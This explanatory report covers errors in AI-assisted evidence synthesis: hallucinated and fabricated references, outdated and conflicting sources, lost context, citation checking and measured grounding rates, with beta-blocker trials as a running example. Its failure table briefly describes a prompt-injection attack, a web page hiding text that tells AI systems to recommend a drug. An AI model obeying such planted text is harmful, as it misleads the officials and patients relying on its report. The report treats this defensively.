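# Controls for hallucination, outdated sources, conflicting sources and synthetic data in AI-assisted evidence synthesis

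## How AI systems assemble evidence, and where errors enter

Evidence synthesis means finding, appraising and combining the studies relevant to a question, using a stated method. Health ministries use it to decide which treatments to pay for, and guideline panels use it to decide what to tell doctors. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of this by hand. AI systems now search the literature, sort the results, copy findings out of papers and draft the report. Some do all of these steps, with a person checking the work at a few points.

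An AI-assisted evidence synthesis can go wrong in six ways. The system can hallucinate, producing a reference or claim that no source supports. It can rely on an outdated source, mishandle sources that disagree, or miss a study or qualification that the conclusion needs. Someone can plant a document to influence its output. Some of what it reads may also be synthetic, generated by another model rather than recorded from the world. The finished sentence often looks the same whichever of these happened, and a safeguard that works against one failure can be useless against another.

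### From question to report

The standard product of evidence synthesis is the systematic review. Reviewers set the question and the rules for including studies before they search, look for every study that fits, and publish how they got from the search to their conclusions. Many reviews also include a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of separate studies into one estimate.

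*Beta-blocker therapy after myocardial infarction* (Cataldo-Miranda, Cao and colleagues, 2026) goes through all the steps in an umbrella review, which is a systematic review of other systematic reviews. Beta-blockers are drugs that slow the heart, and doctors have prescribed them after heart attacks for decades. The first step was to set the question. Reviewers usually break it into five parts, which *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* (Tu, Farina and colleagues, 2026) lists as population, intervention, comparator, outcomes and study design. Here the population was adults after a heart attack, the intervention was at least a year of beta-blockers, and the comparator was no beta-blockers. The outcomes were death from any cause, cardiovascular death and a repeat heart attack, and the eligible study designs were trials and observational studies.

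Cataldo-Miranda and colleagues then searched three databases with a librarian's help and found 1,466 references, or 1,320 without duplicates. During screening, two reviewers independently read the titles and abstracts and excluded 1,284. The team then assessed 38 full texts and kept 12 reviews. (Excluding 1,284 from 1,320 leaves 36, so either two texts came from elsewhere or there was a counting error.) A second search in December 2025 added seven more reviews. Two people independently copied out the results (data extraction) from these 19 reviews and the 52 studies they covered. They also appraised each study for risk of bias, the chance that its design or conduct had skewed its result in one direction.

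Pooling takes a weighted average of the studies' results. If study *i* reports an effect yᵢ (for ratios, its logarithm) with standard error sᵢ, the pooled estimate is Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ. In the random-effects version, which Cataldo-Miranda and colleagues used, wᵢ = 1/(sᵢ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance between studies. More precise studies get more weight, and τ² keeps one very large trial from dominating when the true effect differs from place to place. The seven randomised trials, with 24,191 patients, gave a hazard ratio of 0.89 for death, meaning that patients on the drugs died at 89% of the rate of the others. The 95% confidence interval, 0.78 to 1.01, includes 1, so the trials don't establish any effect on deaths. The review reports this result with a grade for the certainty of the evidence, from high to very low.

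Soares-Weiser argues in *Why evidence synthesis matters in the age of AI* that decision-makers trust systematic reviews because they take in all the relevant research, limit the room for picking convenient studies and report what remains uncertain. She runs Cochrane, which publishes such reviews, so she has an interest here, but the argument doesn't depend on her word. An adviser who doubts the answer on beta-blockers can look up which 26 full texts the reviewers rejected and why, while a chatbot's answer usually comes with no such list. Chatbots fetch pages from the web, Soares-Weiser says, but not systematically.

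Reviews take a long time to produce: Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *PARIS*, cite a mean of 67.3 weeks from registration to publication across 195 reviews.

### What AI does at each step

To search a database, a language model drafts a query, which is a string of terms joined by AND and OR. Cruz and colleagues cite a test of one system, TrialMind, against 100 published reviews. Its searches found between 71% and 83% of the relevant studies, while the human-written baseline queries found 14% to 23%. The comparison is suspect because the baselines were so weak, even though the original reviewers had found the studies. TrialMind's own result matters more, and its searches missed 17% to 29% of the relevant studies.

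Screening has the most evidence behind it. The reviewer writes the eligibility criteria into a prompt and the model sorts the abstracts. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* contrasts this with older machine-learning tools, which needed structured training data for each new application. Sensitivity is the share of eligible studies that a screener keeps, and specificity is the share of ineligible studies that it excludes. Tu and colleagues give a sensitivity of 87.8% to 95.8% and a specificity of 44.2% to 80.9%. Reported figures for some systems are higher. Cruz and colleagues list otto-SR, a 2025 workflow, at 96.7% sensitivity and 97.9% specificity, compared with 81.7% and 98.1% for human reviewers, though those figures come from the system's own preprint.

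A model that screens well on average may still do poorly on the next review. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) tested several models on two reviews and found poor sensitivity in one of the reviews. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, which covers five reviews and uses fairly old models, the model that saved the most work (Qwen 2.5) also missed the most, keeping only 77% to 89% of the eligible studies. Later steps use only the papers that passed screening, so a wrongly dropped paper is normally lost, while a wrongly kept one takes someone a few minutes to read.

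Eligible papers can also be lost between screening and reading. *ReviewPilot* (2026), a multi-agent system for screening and extraction, processed 3,000 records, included 1,341 studies and did not retrieve 336 reports.

Extraction is less reliable. Tu and colleagues list omitted outcomes and invented numbers among the known errors. Invented numbers are especially harmful because the pooling step averages them in with the real ones. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* (Gong, Bang and Shin, 2026) describes an earlier generation of models that filled in a value when a paper didn't report an outcome, instead of recording a gap, at a false-data rate of 5.2%. Errors can also come from PDF parsing. In another of its examples, GPT-4 extracted data with 68.8% accuracy when software had parsed the PDF, and with 100% accuracy when a person had selected the text.

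Published overviews disagree about how well models appraise studies. Gong and colleagues found only slight to moderate agreement between models and human raters (a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.16 to 0.43), while Tu and colleagues report high agreement, particularly for randomised trials. Gong and colleagues searched only up to May 2025, so newer models may explain some of the difference. For pooling results, Tu and colleagues prefer established statistics software to a general-purpose model because the settings behind a model's calculations are often unclear. Drafting appears to be the weakest stage. Zou, Kim and colleagues (2026) had language models screen studies and draft reviews on two liver-disease questions, and their title summarises their conclusion: *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*.

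### How the text travels

A language model on its own writes from patterns it absorbed in training. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives it documents to write from. Usually, software cuts the documents into passages and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software then turns the user's question into a vector, finds the passages with the closest vectors, and puts them into the model's prompt with an instruction to answer from them. The report writer in *DRBench* (2025), a test of research agents on company documents, queries a vector store this way. The procedure doesn't force the model to stick to the passages. A passage can also be close in meaning to the question but no longer valid, since a trial from 1981 and one from 2025 on the same drug can have similar vectors.

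A deep research agent repeats the retrieval many times and then writes a long report with citations. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this process to three actions: searching, which returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short snippets; fetching a page, which returns its text; and stopping. The fetched pages make up an evidence pool D, and the report r is a function of the question q and that pool, r = f(q, D).

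Larger systems divide the work among several agents. In the architecture that *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) presents as typical, a lead agent writes a plan and assigns narrower tasks to sub-agents. Each sub-agent searches, reads and sends back its findings. The lead agent merges them, and a final agent adds the citations. So the agent that writes the report may never process the papers themselves, only what another model wrote about them.

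A single agent can also lose important details when it summarizes its own work. The simple agent in *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) can condense its history into a summary, which then replaces that history in all later turns. Suppose a page reports that beta-blockers helped patients whose hearts pumped slightly below normal, and the summary reads "beta-blockers helped patients after a heart attack". The agent's working text no longer contains the qualification, so the final text can be misleading even if the writing step reproduces the summary exactly.

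Citations carry a similar risk. *A Hierarchical Tree-based approach for creating Configurable and Static Deep Research Agent* (2025) describes an agent whose citation section lists the addresses that the search tool returned. Such a list shows which pages the search found, but not which sentences each page supports, if any.

Yu and colleagues counted errors in 100 reports from each of two deep research systems. Only 44 reports from the first system and 13 from the second were free of the errors they looked for. Claims were weakly grounded in the fetched pages in 25 reports from the first and 80 from the second. Reports neglected contradictions or had lopsided sourcing in 10 and 23 cases, and drifted away from the question in 51 and 7. The comparison between the systems deserves little weight, because GPT-5 both graded the reports and powered the better-scoring system, and language models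 tend to favour their own output. A more useful finding is that about a fifth of the reports from each system (21 and 22) had more than one kind of error, so fixing one kind would not have been enough to correct them.

### Controls, and how to score them

A control is a defined step that prevents, detects or corrects one kind of error in a synthesis. PARIS, the review system that Cruz and colleagues built, has examples of all three types. One preventive control restricts its agents to citing papers from the collected corpus. One detective control has a coordinating agent check that every output file exists and is well-formed before the next step starts. One corrective control lets the system run extra searches if the researcher finds the corpus lopsided, which in one case study raised the number of studies from before 2023 from 1 to 19.

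Each of these controls covers a narrow range of errors. The citation rule guards against invented papers but not false claims about real ones, and a well-formed file can still contain wrong numbers. Cruz and colleagues' own audits found counts that changed from one agent to the next, even though the design calls for agents to recompute them from the decision logs. The audits also found human checkpoints where the researcher had delegated the decision or left no record of it.

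Many detective controls use a judge model, a language model that grades another system's output, for instance by comparing each sentence with the source it cites. The judge makes mistakes too. For a check of this kind, sensitivity is the share of real errors that it flags, and specificity is the share of correct items that it passes. (Papers on judge models often treat a correct answer as the thing to detect, which swaps the two labels.)

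*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses an illustration in which the judge has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. At those rates, a judge checking a report with 100 cited sentences, 10 of them wrong, would flag 7 of the wrong sentences and miss 3, which would reach the ministry even if someone followed up every flag. It would also flag 9 of the 90 correct sentences, so more than half of its 16 flags would be false alarms.

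The judge's overall score misleads as well. It passes 84 sentences, so the report scores 84% when the truth is 90%. Now let 40 sentences be wrong: the judge flags 28 of them plus 6 correct ones and passes 66, and a score of 66% flatters a report that is only 60% right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general relation. If θ is the true share of correct sentences, then

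share passed = θ × specificity + (1 − θ) × (1 − sensitivity).

Anyone who knows the two rates can solve this for θ. In the first case, θ = (0.84 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.9. But people have to label a sample by hand to estimate the rates.

### Six failures behind one sentence

*Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (2025) provides the best available evidence on whether beta-blockers should be routine after a heart attack when the heart still pumps normally. Doctors consider pumping normal when each beat pushes out at least 50% of the blood in the left ventricle, a share called the ejection fraction. The paper pools patient-level data from five randomised trials. Among 17,801 such patients, 8.1% of those assigned to beta-blockers died, had another heart attack or developed heart failure, compared with 8.3% of those not assigned to them, a difference well within chance.

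Any of the six failures can lead an AI system to answer instead, "Beta-blockers should be routine for these patients, because those who take them do better."

| Failure | Definition | Where it enters | How it produces the sentence | Easily confused with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination | Output that no source backs: a fabricated reference, or a claim that its cited source does not bear out | Extraction, writing | The report cites the five-trial analysis for a benefit that the analysis did not find | Outdated source. An outdated source really does contain the claim |
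| Outdated source | A source that was once valid but no longer applies at the date of the question | Search, screening | The report relies on trials from before modern heart-attack care | Source conflict. Conflicting sources can both be current |
| Source conflict | Two or more sources that give incompatible answers to what appears to be the same question | Appraisal, pooling | The system fetched one recent trial with a benefit and one without, and the report mentions only the benefit | Missing context. In a conflict the system has both answers in hand |
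| Missing context | A study, passage or qualification that the conclusion needs and the system did not have or dropped | Search, full-text retrieval, summaries | The benefit held at an ejection fraction of 40–49%, and a summary lost the range | Hallucination. A hallucination adds content; missing context is an omission |
| Adversarial input | A document that someone wrote or altered to steer the system that reads it | Search, page fetching | A web page carries hidden text that tells AI systems to recommend the drugs | Synthetic data. A model can generate text without anyone meaning to steer a reader |
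| Synthetic data | Data or text that a model generated and nobody collected from the world | Search, screening, extraction | A cohort study reports on patients who never existed | Hallucination. With synthetic data the invention sits in the source, and the system may report it faithfully |

Comparing the sentence with the source it cites catches the hallucination, since the five-trial analysis plainly contradicts it. The same check would not flag the old trials, because they did support the drugs. According to the British Cardiovascular Society's *B-blockers in patients post MI with preserved EF*, the case for routine use rests largely on studies from more than four decades ago. A control for outdated sources has to check what has replaced them, and the publication year alone is not enough to determine this. Jernberg (2026), in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*, points out that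 the 2025 American guidelines acknowledged a recent trial with no benefit and left their recommendation unchanged.

To catch conflicting findings, the system needs to compare everything it has retrieved before it starts writing. The American College of Cardiology's *Beta-Blocker Therapy Following MI the Focus of Late-Breaking Research at ESC Congress* (2025) covers one session where investigators presented both REBOOT, which found no benefit from beta-blockers, and BETAMI-DANBLOCK, which found one. A report that cites only BETAMI-DANBLOCK would pass a citation check while omitting the conflicting result. The comparison should also include study design. *Exploring the Impact of Beta-Blockers Post-Acute Myocardial Infarction* pools 13 cohort studies with only three trials and finds lower mortality among people taking beta-blockers, but this may just be because doctors prescribed them to healthier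 patients.

Catching the lost range requires checking the full text. *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure* gives the population along with the benefit, 1,885 patients with an ejection fraction between 40% and 49%. A reviewer who compares the sentence with that passage will see the mismatch, which wouldn't show up in a comparison with a sub-agent's summary. To guard against hidden text on a web page, the system has to keep the content it fetches separate from its instructions. The invented cohort is harder to catch because the paper can be recent, correctly cited and in agreement with other studies, so somebody has to find out whether any hospital treated those patients.

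## References that do not exist

A fabricated reference cites a work or page that never existed. Such references should be the easiest hallucinations to catch, since anyone can look for the cited work, but they have appeared in a draft national AI policy and in the footnotes of US grant rules.

Three other faults look much like a reference to a nonexistent work. A misprinted reference points to a real work but gets a detail wrong, such as the year. A dead link leads to a page that has since gone offline. An accurate reference can also cite a work that doesn't support the sentence, which is a separate kind of hallucination and needs separate checks. An editor can correct a misprint or replace a dead link with an archived copy. If the work never existed, someone has to find evidence for the sentence or delete it.

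A reference is hard to classify when the author and journal are real but the title matches no published paper. A sensible test is whether the details together identify one existing work. The reference is a misprint if the title is a garbled version of something the author published in that journal, and fabricated if the author has published nothing like it there, even if they have twenty other papers in the journal.

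Some footnotes from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) are close to this line. In June 2026 HHS told recipients of its teen pregnancy prevention grants to teach "body literacy", citing seven articles in support. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that an attorney for the groups suing HHS looked them up and stated under oath that two appeared to be made up. Three more named real authors but the wrong journals, under titles that resembled articles those authors had published elsewhere. Crosscheck says that all five "were not real", which goes too far. The three have likely originals, so they are bad misprints. They are also wrongly cited, because the originals don't support what HHS claimed. One is about sexually transmitted infections in adults with several partners, but HHS cited it on adolescents' decisions.

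On 19 August 2026 a federal judge partly granted the plaintiffs' request for a preliminary injunction and barred HHS from carrying out the policy until he rules on the case (Cooper, 2026, *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). HHS had cut tens of millions of dollars in grants before the suit, according to HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026). The judge's opinion describes references that seem not to exist, or not to support the text, as "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". That phrase is not a finding that HHS used AI, although The New Republic's headline, *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies*, presents it as fact.

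### Other official documents

The news site iAfrica describes several earlier cases. In late April 2026, South Africa withdrew the draft national AI policy it had published that month because at least six of the 67 sources in the bibliography were fabricated. The minister responsible said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them.

The May 2025 "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on children's health in the United States cited studies that don't exist and credited others to the wrong authors or journals. The Washington Post found the tag "oaicite" in some of the report's URLs, which suggests the text came from ChatGPT. The White House described the errors as "formatting issues" and posted a revised version within hours.

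The consulting firm Deloitte had to correct two reports it wrote for governments. In September 2025, it confirmed that generative AI had led to errors in the footnotes and reference list of a report for Australia's employment department. Its 526-page health care report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador contained fake citations, and Deloitte reissued it with corrections.

German researchers found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in a 2025 report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were incorrect. George (2026), in *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, describes the agency's faulty references as "AI-generated or otherwise erroneous", so the 26 may include errors other than fabricated references.

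Outsiders, mostly reporters and academics, exposed these errors after publication. Nobody knows how many similar documents had no such readers.

### How common they are

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for fabricated references on a much larger scale, among 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review, and from a sample of PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles.

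A title that no database contains isn't necessarily invented. It may belong to a newspaper article, or the software may have misread it. So Zhao and colleagues didn't try to label individual references. They measured the share of references that they couldn't match to any known work, and followed it from 2020 to August 2025. Through late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, the share was fairly stable, and they took that level as the rate of ordinary errors. They counted the excess in later months as hallucinated. In simplified form (they used a regression),

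hallucinated references = references checked × (unmatched share now − unmatched share before ChatGPT).

By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which mainly holds social science and law papers. Assuming the trend continued to December, Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025 in these four collections alone. The exact figure is not reliable, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

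The design assumes that the rate of ordinary matching errors has not changed. If authors had started to cite more sources that databases don't cover, some of the excess would be real works. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the excess is larger in papers whose wording suggests AI help, and the two are correlated across arXiv's subfields (0.44). The method can also miss fabricated references. As a last resort, Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. A fabricated title that spreads from paper to paper will eventually pass that test, and they found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them.

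Most of the affected papers contain only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Spot checks are therefore a poor control. If one reference in a list of 50 is invented, a random check of ten will miss it four times out of five.

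Existing filters let most non-existent references through. arXiv's moderators don't audit reference lists, but they do reject papers for other problems, and the rejected manuscripts had 4.5 times the hallucination rate of the accepted ones. Even so, 78.8% of the non-existent references passed moderation. Zhao and colleagues also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions, where 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. An AI system that copies references from published papers can therefore pick up fabricated ones.

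Those figures describe papers published under human authors' names. Raw model output is much worse when the model writes references from memory, without a search tool. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 references from ten small and mid-sized models and classed between 11.4% and 56.8% of them, depending on the model, as hallucinated. However, many of these were real references with errors in them. Naser scored each reference out of 100 for how well its title, authors and year matched a database record, and counted any score below 80 as hallucinated. Of the references that failed, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. Another model looked up 75 of these on the web and judged 71 to be genuine. With the cutoff at 65, the range falls to 9.3% to 23.8%. Only 6.0% of the failures, or about 2.5% of all the references, resembled nothing in the databases.

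Naser also concludes that models fabricate references only when asked for references. But the comparison prompts included an instruction not to cite anything, so the lack of citations in those responses is weak evidence for this conclusion.

Requests for recent work make fabrication more likely, which is a problem for policy work because it usually calls for the latest evidence. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four models for references, again without search. Without date limits, they could confirm that 38.1% of Claude Sonnet's references existed. When they asked for papers from a recent window, typically five years, this fell to 11.9%, and for GPT-4o it fell from 23.5% to 1.9%. The models almost always kept to the requested years, so checking only the dates would not have revealed the problem. Naser found the same pattern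 in all ten models.

### Links that lead nowhere

Search should reduce references to sources that do not exist, because a system can cite the pages it finds, but it doesn't eliminate them. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses cited by search-assisted models and deep research agents in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*.

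Their software requests each address. If the server returns an error or doesn't answer, the link counts as non-resolving, with an exception for sites that refuse automated visitors. The software then looks for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive has a copy from any date, the page once existed and the link is stale. If it has none, Rao and colleagues call the link hallucinated. In other words,

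hallucinated links = non-resolving links − stale links.

In a test of ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded, between 3.0% and 13.3% of links were hallucinated and between 5.4% and 18.5% did not resolve. Google's deep research agent had the highest hallucination rate, while OpenAI's had one of the lowest, at 3.5%. The two agents had a higher pooled hallucination rate than the eight search-assisted models (10.7% against 4.8%), but Google's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links, so the gap reflects that product more than agents in general. In a second test, with three newer models and 168,021 links, 8.2% of links did not resolve overall, and 10.8% did not resolve in health care and medicine.

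Rao and colleagues' method counts a real page as hallucinated if the archive never saved it and it has since gone offline. This pushes up their hallucination rates, as they acknowledge in a footnote, so the method doesn't support their claim that the rates are lower bounds.

How much this matters depends on *c*, the share of real but now dead pages that the archive saved. If a system's stale rate is *s*, its true rate of dead links is *s*/*c*, and the difference, *s*/*c* − *s*, was counted as hallucinated. OpenAI's agent had 6.6% stale links and 3.5% hallucinated ones. If *c* is 80%, about 1.7 of those 3.5 points are really dead pages, and if *c* is 65%, nearly all of them are. (Both values are assumptions; Rao and colleagues didn't measure coverage for these links.) For Google's agent, a *c* of 80% only lowers the hallucinated rate from 13.3% to 12.0%. GPT-4.1 had no stale links, so its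 rate stays at 5.4%. The highest rate in the study is therefore fairly robust to this correction, but some of the low ones might be mostly link rot.

Rao and colleagues turned their test into a small tool called urlhealth and let three models use it to check their links and replace bad ones while answering 435 questions. The share of non-resolving links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper's headline result is therefore less than 1%, but its more detailed breakdown gives 2.4% for GPT-5.1 (0.6% dead links plus 1.8% likely hallucinated ones), which is still a large improvement.

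A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had just flagged, in some cases for up to 14 rounds. Using ordinary software to block flagged links would be safer than relying on the model to act on the warning. Even a model that acts on the warning may replace a dead link with any page that loads.

The tool also classified 10% to 20% of the links as unknown, because it recognises only two responses: the page itself and a "page not found" error. Most of the unknowns come from sites that block automated visitors or limit how often they can request pages. Rao and colleagues opened 600 of the unknown links in a real browser and found that 32% showed the page, 11% were dead and 57% led to a paywall or some other barrier on a working site.

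They count the 57% as alive, but a working site doesn't prove that the page exists. A publisher that blocks robots may refuse an address that a model made up in the same way as a real one. Their hallucination rates could therefore be too low for some systems, which is another reason not to read them as a bound in either direction. This is a particular problem for evidence synthesis because the blocking sites are mostly academic publishers. For a journal article, looking up the work in a bibliographic database makes more sense than testing the link.

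A working link does not prove that the cited paper exists. Rao and colleagues mention an early study of ChatGPT in which invented papers carried PubMed IDs belonging to unrelated articles, so checking only that the page loads would not have caught any of them.

### Checking a reference list

The best preventive control is to let the system cite only documents that it has actually retrieved, as PARIS does with its fixed corpus. Software can enforce this by comparing each citation with the list of retrieved documents. Many reports arrive without such a list, though, and then someone has to check the references afterwards. The procedure has four steps:

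1. **Parse.** Software splits each reference into title, authors, year, journal and DOI (the permanent code that publishers give an article). If it can't read an entry, the entry goes to a person.
2. **Match.** The software looks up the DOI, if there is one, and confirms that the title in the record is the same. It also searches for the title in bibliographic databases such as Crossref and Semantic Scholar, and scores the closest records.
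3. **Look again.** References without a good match get a second search, with a cleaned-up title and a broader source such as Google Scholar. A web page gets an archive lookup. An entry that appears in Google Scholar only because other papers cite it doesn't count as a match.
4. **Decide.** A person takes whatever is left and looks in the journal's table of contents and the author's list of publications. The reference then gets a final label: real, misprinted, dead link or fabricated.

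The second search removes many false alarms. Zhao and colleagues matched 95.1% of their references at the first attempt. After they set aside non-academic sources and extracted the titles again, only 1.54% remained unmatched, which they then searched for in Google Scholar. A policy report would probably leave more references for the human step, since it cites ministry documents and statistics that these databases don't cover.

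Zhao, Tang and Qian give an exact rule for the scoring in step 2. Each candidate record gets

score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × journal,

where each part runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement). A reference with a score of at least 0.85 counts as existing, one below 0.60 counts as fabricated, and anything in between is unresolved.

The formula shows why an invented title under a real author's name is so hard for software to detect. If the author, year and journal all match some other paper, the reference scores 0.40 before title similarity is counted. It then counts as fabricated only if the title similarity is below one third. Between one third and three quarters it is unresolved, and above that it passes. Two papers by the same person on the same subject can easily share a third of their title words.

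A hand check of 100 references supports this worry. People judged 45 of them fabricated, of which the software had labelled 29 "fabricated" and 16 "unresolved". A team that acted only on the "fabricated" label would have missed more than a third of the invented references. A team that also looked into the unresolved ones would have caught all 45, but would have had to look up 6 of the 37 real ones too. The sample is small, and the human checkers couldn't settle 18 of the references. For a report to a ministry, it seems reasonable to drop any reference for which nobody can produce the document.

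Naser suggests filtering references without a database by asking several models the same question and keeping the references that more than one of them gives. Of the titles that only one model gave, 16.5% matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of those given by two models and over 90% of those given by three or more. Different models tend to invent different titles, so a title that recurs is more likely to be real. But famous papers recur most, and the filter would tend to discard obscure trials that a systematic review also needs. It is therefore better suited to deciding which references to check first.

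As with a judge model, many of the flags will be false alarms. Suppose a report has 200 references, 4 of them fabricated, and a check catches 95% of the fabricated references but also flags 2% of the real ones. On average, it will flag 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 fabricated references and 0.02 × 196 = 3.9 real ones. Deleting every flagged reference would therefore remove about as many real references as fabricated ones.

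The share of flags that are correct depends on the share of references in the list that are fabricated. At 0.27%, the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central, about one flag in nine would be correct. At 13.3%, the rate for links from Google's agent, about seven in eight would be. The same check could therefore look excellent in a test on raw model output and poor on a list that a careful author has already cleaned.

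Even with half the flags wrong, the check is worth running on the 200 references, because a person can look up the roughly eight flagged entries by hand in an afternoon. If each of the four fabrications has an independent 95% chance of being caught, at least one will be missed in about 19% of such reports (1 − 0.95⁴). In practice, the chances aren't equal. An invented title that closely resembles a real paper by the same author is the most likely to get past the software, and probably past a tired reader too.

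## Real sources that do not support the claim

A report can cite only real sources and still make claims that those sources do not support. Finding an unsupported claim usually takes longer than finding a fabricated reference, because someone has to read the source and compare it with the claim.

### What counts as support

A passage supports a claim if a reader who knew nothing else about the subject could conclude from it that the claim is true. Researchers call this entailment. The definition deliberately excludes background knowledge. A cardiologist may know that a sentence about beta-blockers is correct, but a ministry official who follows the citation can judge it only from the cited page.

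*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests whether language models can back clinical claims with exact quotes from guidelines. The judge model may use the user's question to work out which patients a sentence is about, but not as evidence for the claim.

A real source can fail to support a claim in four ways. In the five-trial analysis of beta-blockers, 8.1% of patients assigned to the drugs and 8.3% of the others died, had another heart attack or developed heart failure. The claim that the drugs improved these outcomes contradicts the analysis. A claim about tiredness is absent from the source if the cited passage covers only those three outcomes. The claim that beta-blockers are useless after any heart attack overstates the result, because all these patients had hearts that pumped normally. A report that gives the 8.1% as 1.8% has altered a number.

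An overstated claim usually needs narrower wording, while one that is absent from the cited source needs a different source. A claim that the source contradicts has to be reversed or deleted. An altered number is also a contradiction, but it is worth labeling separately because software can often find it by comparing figures.

It is easy to overstate what a source shows. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) tied each of its 15 quantitative claims to an exact quote from the claim's source, and five failed this check. One contradicted the source and four were broader than the evidence, even though its author had read the papers and had no deadline.

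Some claims need two sources together. For example, "Beta-blockers helped patients with an ejection fraction of 40–49% but not those at 50% or above" may need one study for each half. Neither study supports the whole sentence, so a checker that reads them one at a time will reject the claim both times. The checker should read both passages together and confirm that they concern the same drug and comparable outcomes. Otherwise the sentence may draw a comparison that the sources don't support.

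A true claim can also carry the wrong citation. The claim is then unsupported, because a reader who follows the citation won't find the evidence. Citing the right source fixes this, while deleting the claim would discard a correct finding.

### Citation precision and recall

Two measures summarise how well the citations in a text hold up:

citation recall = claims that their citations, taken together, fully support / claims that need a citation

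citation precision = citations that support at least part of their claim / all citations

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) traces both to ALCE, a 2023 benchmark for text with citations. Later versions differ in details such as partial credit.

Here is an invented paragraph of five claims. Source A is the five-trial analysis, and source B is the study of patients with ejection fractions of 40–49%.

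| Claim | Cites | Result | Claim supported? | Good citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Among patients whose hearts pumped normally, 8.1% of those on beta-blockers died, had another heart attack or developed heart failure | A | A gives this figure | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Without the drugs, the figure was 9.3% | A | A gives 8.3% | No | 0 of 1 |
| The drugs helped patients at 40–49% but not those at 50% or above | A, B | A and B each cover one half | Yes | 2 of 2 |
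| The study of the 40–49% range had 1,885 patients | A | True, but the figure is in B | No | 0 of 1 |
| Doctors have prescribed these drugs after heart attacks for decades | None | True, but uncited | No | None given |

Recall is 2/5, or 40%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. If the checker compared each claim with one source at a time and required full support, only the first of the five pairs would pass, and the paragraph would score 20%.

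Correcting the 9.3% figure and citing B for the fourth claim would raise recall to 80% and precision to 100%. Deleting the second, fourth and fifth claims would raise both to 100%, but would remove most of the paragraph. Anyone reporting these scores should therefore also report how many claims remain.

### Does retrieval ground the answer?

It's tempting to trust a deep research agent because it looks things up. Spelled out, the argument is:

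1. The system fetches real documents.
2. The documents deal with the subject of the claim.
3. Each sentence that the model writes follows from the documents.
4. Each citation points to the documents that the sentence came from.
5. Therefore, the cited sources support the sentences.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true, and the first two usually are. The third is the main weakness, because the model can still mix the documents with patterns from its training, merge two findings into one or add a figure that no document contains. The fourth can fail even when the third holds, because a correct sentence can lose its citation or be given the wrong one.

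*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026), a review of 44 healthcare studies published up to April 2025, reports that retrieval-augmented generation reduced hallucinations by 30–50%. The studies were too different to pool, so this range is rough, but even a 50% reduction leaves half of the hallucinations in place.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested the premises more directly by giving 14 models web search and research questions from a set of 130. Software split the models' reports into sentences, paired each sentence with its citations, fetched the cited pages and checked whether the links worked. A judge model then decided whether each page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

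For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links worked. For the 11 frontier models, more than 80% of citations were on topic, but only 38.9% (GPT-5 Mini) to 76.8% (Claude Opus 4.5) passed the factual check. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7% led to a relevant page, but only 47.7% of its citations passed the factual check. A reader who clicks a link and skims the page would probably think the source supports the claim.

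Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models searched by changing the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches and page fetches.

| Tool calls | GPT-5.4, factual check passed | Claude Opus 4.6, factual check passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

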